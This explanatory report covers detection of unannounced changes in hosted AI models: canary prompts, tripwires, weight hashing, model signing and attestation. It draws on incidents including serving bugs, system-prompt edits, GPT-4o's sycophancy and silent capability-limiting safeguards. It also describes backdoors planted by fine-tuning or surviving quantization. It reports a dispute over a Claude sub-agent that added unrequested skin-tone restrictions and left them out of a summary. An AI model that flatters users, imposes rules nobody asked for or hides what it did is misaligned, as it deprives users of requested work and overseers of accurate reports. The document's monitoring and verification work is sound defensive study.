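# Detecting unexpected changes in deployed AI models with canary prompts, tripwires and comparisons of weights

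## What makes up a deployed model, and who can check it?

A large language model generates an answer one piece of text at a time, computing at each step how likely each possible next piece is. Most people and firms that use such a model don't have a copy of it. They send requests to a provider, often through an API (an interface through which one program calls another), and the provider runs the model on its own machines. The provider can change what it runs without changing the product's name. Some changes are improvements, others save money or come from mistakes, and an attacker could also make one. Change detection means comparing the current service with a reference, which is either a trusted earlier version or a stored record of how that version behaved.

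Many providers offer version-pinned endpoints, addresses that should keep serving one fixed version of a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists who relies on this: developers who don't want their applications to break, researchers who need to repeat experiments, and regulators who assess a model once and then assume that the API still serves it. None of them has a practical way to verify that the model is still the same.

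The word "model" is too narrow for the deployed system that answers a request. That system includes the model's weights (the numbers set by training, billions of them in a large model), the system prompt, the sampling settings, the serving software, the hardware, the routing and the filters. A change in any of these can change the answer.

### One request from start to finish

When a customer's program sends the question "What is the capital of Australia?" to a hosted model, a router first picks a machine to handle it. Large services run many copies of a model, and the copies need not be identical. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that sends requests to a less busy variant when load is heavy, and another that sends only a fraction of its traffic to a cheaper model so that customers are less likely to notice. Routing can also go wrong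 by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the changes a detector should catch, errors that direct requests to misconfigured servers.

The software then assembles the full input. It puts the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the provider or the deploying firm, in front of the question. The end user normally doesn't see these instructions. The software may also add documents from a database. Editing one sentence in a system prompt can alter every conversation without changing the weights, as happened with xAI's Grok on the platform X in 2025. Next, the software splits the text into tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model works with.

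The tokens pass through the model's layers. At each layer the model computes an activation for every token, a vector of numbers that feeds the next layer, and the last layer produces a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Most of the changes that people have in mind when they speak of "a different model" happen here:

- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which alters its weights. The new weights minus the reference weights are the weight difference, written ΔW for a single matrix.
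- LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original matrices alone and adds to each chosen one a small low-rank matrix, the product of two thin ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA update of rank 8 takes 65,536 numbers, where full fine-tuning can alter 16.8 million.
- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 8 in place of 16. This saves memory and money and shifts the outputs slightly.
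- A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. An attacker can put one in by fine-tuning on poisoned data.

A provider can also swap in a different model. Even with the same weights, a new version of the GPU software, a different chip or another compiler can alter the arithmetic enough to change the logits.

The software turns logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature:

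P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "Canberra" with a logit of 2 and "Sydney" with a logit of 1. At temperature 1, Canberra has a probability of 0.73 and Sydney 0.27. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap to 0.88 and 0.12, while raising it to 2 narrows it to 0.62 and 0.38. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks Canberra every time. A token's log probability is the logarithm of its probability at temperature 1, which is −0.313 for Canberra.

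If a little fine-tuning raises Canberra's logit from 2 to 2.05, its probability rises from 0.731 to 0.741. Someone who reads only the answers would see about one more "Canberra" in every hundred and could easily attribute that to chance. A customer who can see the log probability, which rises from −0.313 to −0.300, may notice the change after a few requests if it is larger than the service's nondeterminism (variation in an unchanged model's answers to the same input).

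The software then samples one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The answers depend on the sampling settings as well as the model, so a provider can change the answers by changing a default setting. These settings include temperature, limits on length, and top-p, which restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up a given share of the probability.

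The last component is the filters, separate programs that inspect requests or answers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers in several current Claude models that can decline a request, which the customer can then retry on another Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, the checks on Claude Fable 5 run on every request and sometimes flag harmless technical work. To the customer, a stricter classifier therefore looks much like a more cautious model. These refusals are at least marked, but WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized for earlier Fable 5 safeguards that altered some answers without notice.

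### Three different questions

Has anything changed? What has changed? Does the change matter? A method that answers one of these well may be useless for the others.

The first is the easiest to state mathematically, though researchers don't all define it the same way. Cai and colleagues consider the provider honest if, for every prompt the customer might send, the model that actually runs gives each possible answer the same probability as the advertised model does. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) instead define it by whether the parameters at the time of the test equal those at the time of the reference. A comparison of weight files and a test of answers can therefore disagree even when both work correctly. For example, a new system prompt changes the answers but not the weights, and a well-made backdoor may leave almost every ordinary answer unchanged even though it changes the weights. A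 behavioural test also can't include every prompt, so it gives little evidence about a trigger that nobody thought to include.

A test can detect a change without identifying what changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 test, which uses log probabilities, cannot tell an infrastructure change from a model update. They argue that any systematic change in outputs can harm reproducibility and that providers should disclose it whatever the cause. That standard is fair for a researcher repeating an experiment, but a firm whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries has little reason to care about a change in the third decimal place of a log probability.

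So whether a change matters depends on how the model is used. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and found that monitoring is largely specific to each use case. A bank and a game studio can run the same endpoint, see the same shift and reasonably disagree about whether it matters.

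### Who can see what

What someone can check depends mostly on their access to the model. With black-box access, they see only the output text. With grey-box access, they also see output probabilities. With white-box access, they hold the weights and can also compute activations. The meaning of "grey-box" varies. Work on change detection usually uses it for access to log probabilities. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use it for any limited view of the internals. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use it for a firm that holds logs, prompts and tool records but no weights.

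| Who checks | Usual access | Has anything changed? | What has changed? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Black-box, sometimes grey-box | Yes, with statistical tests | Seldom | Yes, for its own use |
| Regulator | Black-box, unless the provider cooperates | Yes, if it kept a reference | Only with the provider's records | In part, by testing for the harms it oversees |
| Developer running its own service | White-box, plus deployment records | Yes, for files exactly and for live answers statistically | Often, with work | In part, since it doesn't know every use |

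A customer can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. When Cai and colleagues tried this, they got family names such as "Gemma" at best. Direct questions about size or quantization succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt identifying the models as Meta's Llama made even the family names much less accurate.

Customers therefore have to rely on measurement, and how much they can measure varies by service. Seven of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues list for March 2025 returned at least one log probability per token. The share was lower when counted by endpoint. In 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues got log probabilities from 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. OpenAI still offers up to 20 log probabilities per position through one of its interfaces, according to the reference page *Create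 chat completion*, though models differ in which settings they support.

Other controls are disappearing. OpenRouter lists temperature, top-p and top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) as settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports, so customers of that model cannot hold the sampling fixed. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a "system fingerprint", an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration, but OpenAI now marks that field as deprecated. The fingerprint was useful for catching routine updates, but the provider reported it, so a dishonest or compromised provider could have left it unchanged when the model changed. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes many users of commercial services as having only a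 fixed interface, with no control over sampling and no view of internal logs.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so customers can run their own copy and compare the hosted service with it. They have white-box access to their copy but only black-box or grey-box access to the service, so they can establish that the two differ but may struggle to say why.

A regulator investigating after an incident has a harder task. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a case in which a financial firm's assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the firm's database, an injected prompt or a model update. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and documents, and the provider can examine the training data and weights. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs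 and has to infer the cause from behaviour, with much lower confidence. If the provider has updated the model since the incident, the regulator may be testing a different system from the one that did the harm, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend preserving transcripts, timestamps and API versions.

Casper and colleagues point out that outside tests also can't separate the parts of a system, so an auditor who sees a refusal can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) still argues for outside tests, because a black-box test shows how the whole system behaves in practice. Both points are correct. The developer needs outside tests too, because a developer can confirm that the weight file on disk is the right one and still miss a router that sends some traffic elsewhere.

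### Names for the checks

A canary prompt is a fixed test prompt, sent repeatedly, whose expected answers are on record. It can be very short; Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used the single letter "x" in 2025. A known-trigger check tests whether an input known to have produced a distinctive response does so now. A developer who has removed a backdoor might run one after each update to make sure that the old trigger still does nothing, but the check can't detect triggers that nobody has found.

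A tripwire is a condition, set in advance, that triggers an alarm and a planned response when it is met. For example, an operator might set its system to send all traffic back to the previous version and call an engineer after three canary tests fail in a row. Many organisations lack an agreed response, and one participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear what the plan is "for when an anomaly is detected". Model diffing means comparing two models' weights, activations or outputs to learn what differs between them, so it helps answer the second question, while canary prompts mostly help answer the first.

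Several related terms are easily confused with canary prompts. Canary strings are unique sequences of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that AI developers can keep those files out of training data and later test whether a model has memorised them. A canary release is a rollout of a new version to a small group of users before everyone else. It introduces a change rather than testing for one, and while it lasts, two customers may get different versions under the same name. Decoy credentials, some of them sold as "canary tokens", are fake passwords or keys that no legitimate user has reason to use, so an attempt to use one suggests an intruder, whether or not the model has changed.

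### False alarms and missed changes

Every statistical check can make two kinds of error. It can report a change when there was none (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed change). Suppose a detector scores each comparison with the reference, with higher scores for bigger apparent differences, and someone tests it on eight cases where they know whether the model changed. The four unchanged cases score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the four changed cases score 4, 5, 7 and 8.

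If the alarm goes off at scores of 4 or above, the detector catches all four changes and raises one false alarm, for the unchanged case that scored 6. Raising the threshold to 7 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses two changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) define a detector's accuracy by the sum of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, which is 0.25 at the lower threshold and 0.5 at the higher one. That sum gives both errors equal weight, but an operator who has to investigate every alarm may consider false alarms worse.

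AUC measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. The example has 16 pairs of one changed and one unchanged case, and the changed case scores higher in 14, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

A test with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. A customer who tests one endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms, even if the provider changed the model only once that year.

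## Which unannounced or unexpected changes are documented, and why were they missed?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, July 2023) was an early and widely read attempt to measure whether a hosted model was changing while its name stayed the same. It compared how the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. Between the two versions, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse without announcing it.

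Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to the study within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). Every number in the prime test was prime, so a model that couldn't tell primes from composites would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite". When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version had mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed "composite". In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running directly, and the study hadn't checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour, which is easy to confuse with a loss of capability.

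Chen and his colleagues then revised the test to include composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on the revised test fell from 84% to 51%, which is about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. So the objection explained much of the original drop, but not all of it. They attributed part of the remaining drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. Customers' software that ran GPT-4's code without editing it broke in June whether or not the model could still program.

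### Faults in the serving software

Three faults in the software that serves Claude degraded some of its answers between August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains each in detail.

The first fault began on August 5, when the router started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic over the available machines, increased the number of short requests sent to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.

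The errors affected some customers and platforms more than others. Routing was "sticky": follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so one customer could be affected repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. A customer who tested Claude through Vertex AI would therefore have learned almost nothing about the service that Anthropic's direct customers were getting.

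The second fault came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to its TPUs, AI chips designed by Google. The software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear in that place. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

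The third fault, which had a longer history, affected how the software chose tokens. The software has to find the most likely candidates, and because a large model runs across many chips, this means comparing probabilities computed on different chips. Anthropic's models computed them with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the calculation could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes that token was dropped. In the earlier example of a two-token vocabulary, losing "Canberra" would leave only "Sydney", even though the weights were intact.

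Anthropic had noticed a symptom of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch in precision, and they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens called approximate top-k. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip handles together). The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared also depended on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

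Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers made spot checks, and it released new versions to small groups of users first. The evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the finished task may record a success. The evaluations were also too noisy to show a small drop in quality. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made it hard to find examples of the problems. The complaints seemed contradictory because three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms.

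The load-balancing change also shows a weakness of testing only at release. Nobody would ordinarily treat it as a change to the model, and it came more than three weeks after the routing error it made worse. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A handful of test prompts would still usually miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

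The postmortem also states that Anthropic never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The three bugs it describes can explain these complaints without a deliberate reduction. But customers can't tell from an account of one incident whether Anthropic keeps the general promise.

### Changes to the product around the model

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced more than a month of complaints to three changes outside the model and its servers, in Claude Code and two related products. Claude Code is a program that sits between the user and the model. It supplies the system prompt, sets how much reasoning to request and selects which parts of the conversation to send back to the model on each turn. The API was unaffected, so canary prompts sent through it with fixed settings would correctly have shown no change while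 Claude Code users were getting worse results.

The first change was deliberate. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because in high mode the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in an in-product dialog and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the new default, and many complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. The company reversed the decision on April 7. Better detection would not have prevented this change, because Anthropic had announced it and knew from its tests that results would be slightly worse.

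The second was a bug in code that Anthropic shipped on March 26. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. The new code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected, since the shortened history no longer matched the stored copy that makes repeated requests cheaper.

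This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only when a session sat idle for over an hour and then continued for several turns, which few automated tests cover. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and one suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

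The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and the line went live on April 16. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* overstates this result as a 3% drop in quality, although the figure comes from a single evaluation. The incident does show that a test suite can miss a regression because it leaves out the tasks that got worse.

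Complaints began in early March, and Anthropic says it found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), the company's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

Some users had gathered their own evidence. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo that covered 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. The shift in tool use fits Anthropic's explanation well. The finding about reasoning is harder to interpret because Anthropic had also changed what the program displayed, and someone who measures reasoning by what appears in a log may count hidden text as missing.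 TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount* reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said a setting introduced in February only hid the reasoning from view.

A benchmark comparison that circulated with the complaints repeated the mistake of 2023. TechDefused reports that the testing platform BridgeBench recorded a fall in accuracy from 83.3% to 68.3%, which moved the model from second to tenth in its rankings. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the two runs had used different sets of tasks, and that results on the comparable tasks had changed only modestly. Claude Code did have problems that spring, but the BridgeBench result was poor evidence of them.

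InfoQ also relays a Reddit complaint, which the postmortem doesn't address, that Claude Code hands tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. In an automated pipeline, a user may not notice the effect until several steps later. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, wanted Anthropic at least to tell users when it changes the system prompt.

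Two unexpected changes in the behavior of xAI's Grok in 2025 also came from its prompt. In February users found that the prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking for approval. On May 14 the Grok account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said on X that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning and had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

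Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. In a statement on July 12, 2025, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had brought back outdated instructions. Among other things, these told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said that the faulty code ran for 16 hours and that the underlying language model was not the cause. The May reforms covered people who edit the prompt, but in July a software update changed which instructions reached the model. A published prompt shows only what a company intends to run, so confirming what the model receives requires checking the assembled input.

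### An update that passed its tests

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, users soon noticed that the model flattered them, endorsed poor ideas and encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

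The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful when OpenAI tested them separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training tries to increase. People often prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so these impressions were its only evidence against the favourable results. It released the update, and later called that the wrong decision. The user ratings couldn't be an independent check, because the preference for agreeable answers that had shaped the training also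 made the new version look good in the live comparison.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A customer comparing answers before and after April 25 might well have detected a difference, but would have needed a test for flattery to know it was harmful.

### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a restriction that it deliberately hid from users. The restriction applied to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as designing specialised chips or building the systems that train large models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage from the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's testing and safeguards. Fable 5 visibly passed flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to another model, but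 it would still answer requests about frontier AI development, less effectively and without notifying the user.

According to the system card, Anthropic could modify the prompt, add steering vectors (directions that shift the model's activations) or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that includes LoRA. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

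Outsiders learned of the restriction by reading about it in a 319-page document. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that the launch blog post left this category out. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that protests began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologized.

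Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reason for having hidden the safeguards. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes time to make one robust enough. A hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, which allowed Anthropic to launch quickly with few false positives. This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for competitors trying to get around the restriction, but not for legitimate researchers, who may spend days on a bad answer without suspecting the cause. Under the new policy, flagged requests visibly go to Opus 4.8, and API customers receive a reason for the refusal. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on June 11.

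A canary prompt would probably have missed the restriction even if it had been about chip design. The restriction was present from the first day, so a customer's earliest record of Fable 5 would already have contained the weakened answers, and later tests would have matched it. The natural model to compare it with was Mythos 5, which has the same weights without some of the safeguards, but only a few trusted partners could use it.

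### How long the changes lasted

Researchers monitoring live services from outside have detected other unannounced changes. In the cases below, the dates come from the provider's own account.

| Change | In effect | Time to fix or reversal | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | 30 days | Worse answers, for some users only |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | 8 days | Foreign characters, broken code |
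| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | 34 days | Less capable work |
| Repeated loss of reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | 15 days | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | 4 days | Somewhat worse code |
| Outdated Grok instructions | July 7 to July 8, 2025 | 16 hours | Antisemitic public posts |
| GPT-4o update | April 25 to April 28, 2025 | 3 days until the rollback began | Flattery |

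Anthropic deployed the fix for the misrouting on September 4, but it did not reach some platforms until the middle of the month or later. Conspicuous failures generally ended sooner than vague ones. Anyone could recognise the Grok posts as wrong from a single example, whereas a somewhat worse programming answer looks like bad luck until someone compares many answers. The word limits are an exception. Anthropic found them quickly only because it was already investigating other complaints.

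### What user impressions can't settle

User reports exposed most of these problems, and Anthropic says they helped it find the causes in both 2025 and 2026. But a report of bad behaviour doesn't establish that the deployed system has changed, let alone that someone changed it on purpose. A dispute in November 2026 was about this distinction.

Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking app Keeper, accused Claude of secretly rewriting his company's code. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, he said that an audit with a Google model had found new rules that made Keeper's software ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone. He published a code change co-authored by Claude Opus 5.5 that treated skin tone as a protected field, along with a test in which the software removed a member's explicit preference. He estimated that the changes affected about 6.5% of members.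 He also alleged that Claude had sabotaged a model that estimates IQ, but had not released the logs for that claim.

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too firmly to rules it has set for itself during a long task, and said that several models behaved this way. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) notes that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research.

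The published code is good evidence that the software ignored some members' preferences, but much weaker evidence about why. In Mint's timeline, a sub-agent (a helper process that the main agent starts) extended an existing restriction to skin tone about half an hour after an engineer had asked for members' ethnicities. That sequence fits Arbus's explanation. Claude also reportedly left skin tone out of a summary for Keeper's leadership, which could be concealment or a poor summary.

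None of this shows whether Opus 5.5 had changed since Keeper began using it. To find out, someone would have to give an earlier version and the current one the same code and instructions, run each many times, and compare how often such restrictions appear. Even a clear difference would not show whether anyone intended the restrictions, because a hidden instruction, a side effect of training and an agent's own notes can all produce the same line of code. Arbus's denial is just as hard for a customer to verify, because only Anthropic can inspect the training. After the hidden safeguards of June, some users had reason to want evidence beyond the company's own statements.

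## Can hashes, signatures and attestation prove that nothing changed?

Anyone who holds a model's weight files can tell whether they have changed by comparing the files' current hashes with earlier ones. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of a 60-gigabyte file gives a completely different one. Two files could in principle share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256.

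System administrators used this idea long before language models existed. Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford released Tripwire, a free program for Unix computers, on November 2, 1992. Kim and Spafford (1993) explain in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* that they wrote it after a series of break-ins in which administrators struggled to find all the hidden entrances intruders had left. Tripwire stored a fingerprint of each file the administrator wanted to watch. It later recomputed the fingerprints and listed every file added, deleted or changed. The name came from "trap files", which were placed as bait to reveal anyone who opened them.

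The fingerprints had to be long. On a workstation of the time, an attacker needed 0.42 seconds to find an altered login program with the same 16-bit fingerprint as the original, and four hours to match a 32-bit one. When Kim and Spafford fingerprinted 254,686 files, they found thousands of accidental matches with 16-bit fingerprints and none with 128-bit ones.

They also described two problems that operators of models still face. An intruder who can edit the stored fingerprints can make an altered file look genuine, so they recommended keeping the fingerprints on read-only media. Most changes to files are harmless, so a report that lists them all can make an important one easy to miss.

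### From a hash to a signed model

A model release usually includes several weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Someone who downloads it needs a trustworthy set of reference hashes for all of them. Model signing supplies one. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced. The file format followed in June, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it. Signing and checking a model works as follows:

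1. The publisher computes a hash of every file. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the tool supports SHA-256 and another function, BLAKE2, and can hash a large file in pieces.
2. The tool writes the list of files and hashes into a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
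4. The recipient's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature.
5. The recipient loads the model only if both checks succeed.

If an attacker changes a weight, the model no longer matches the manifest, and if they edit the manifest to match, the signature is no longer valid. The attacker could still sign the edited manifest with a different key, so the recipient also has to specify whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives an example that uses Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to login identities. The command that verifies a model takes the expected signer's identity and the name of the company that confirms that identity. NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF format to sign each version of its own models.

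A file that passed a check when it was downloaded may have changed by the time a server loads it, so an operator should repeat the check immediately before loading. Even then, someone with enough access to the server could alter the weights in memory.

### When the hash changes but the model doesn't, and the reverse

A hash depends on how a file stores its numbers as well as on the numbers themselves. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) quantized models on two kinds of processor. Where a block of weights was all zeros, the processors wrote different bytes for the same values. The files had different hashes, but a model loaded from either would have had the same weights.

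Other differences altered the weights slightly. Liu and Tsai quantized one model into four formats on an Apple machine and a Linux machine, using the same software release. The resulting weights differed in three of the four formats. The Apple version combined a multiplication and an addition into one operation, so it rounded once where the Linux version rounded twice. This occasionally changed the scale chosen for a block of weights. In one format, the two versions scored 10.744 and 10.750 on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. That difference is well within what chance could produce.

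Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized file made by someone other than the developer. That person can sign the file, but the signature proves only who made it, and a dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored file too. To show that the file is a faithful copy, someone has to repeat the quantization from the developer's signed weights and get the same bytes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for local use, and found that none recorded enough information to do this.

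Failure to reproduce a model file exactly is mostly a record-keeping problem. For four repositories, researchers worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision chosen for each weight matrix, and could then reproduce seven of eight files exactly. An approximate comparison would be easier but less safe. The researchers' statistical test could distinguish legitimate variation from tampering spread evenly through the weights, but it failed to detect a targeted edit to one part of the model.

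The opposite case is more common in hosted services. For example, when Anthropic added word limits to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026, the hash of every weight file would have stayed the same. A provider can hash the prompt too, but the serving software may still send the model different instructions, as happened with Grok in July 2025.

A matching hash is also no evidence that the original model was sound. If OpenAI had signed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, the signature would have been valid, because that was the model OpenAI meant to release. A signature would also be valid for a model that was backdoored before signing. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that misbehave only after quantization, and anyone who repeats the quantization will reproduce the malicious file bit for bit. Google (2025) wants to extend signing to training datasets and other records,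 which would help investigators trace the source of a bad model after an incident.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

A customer of a hosted model has no file to hash. The provider could publish a hash, but the customer would have to trust the provider's claim that it belongs to the running model. Attestation replaces part of that trust with trust in the chip's manufacturer.

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current AI servers. When the environment starts, the hardware measures the software being loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The customer receives one signed report from the processor and another from the GPU, and checks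 both before sending any data.

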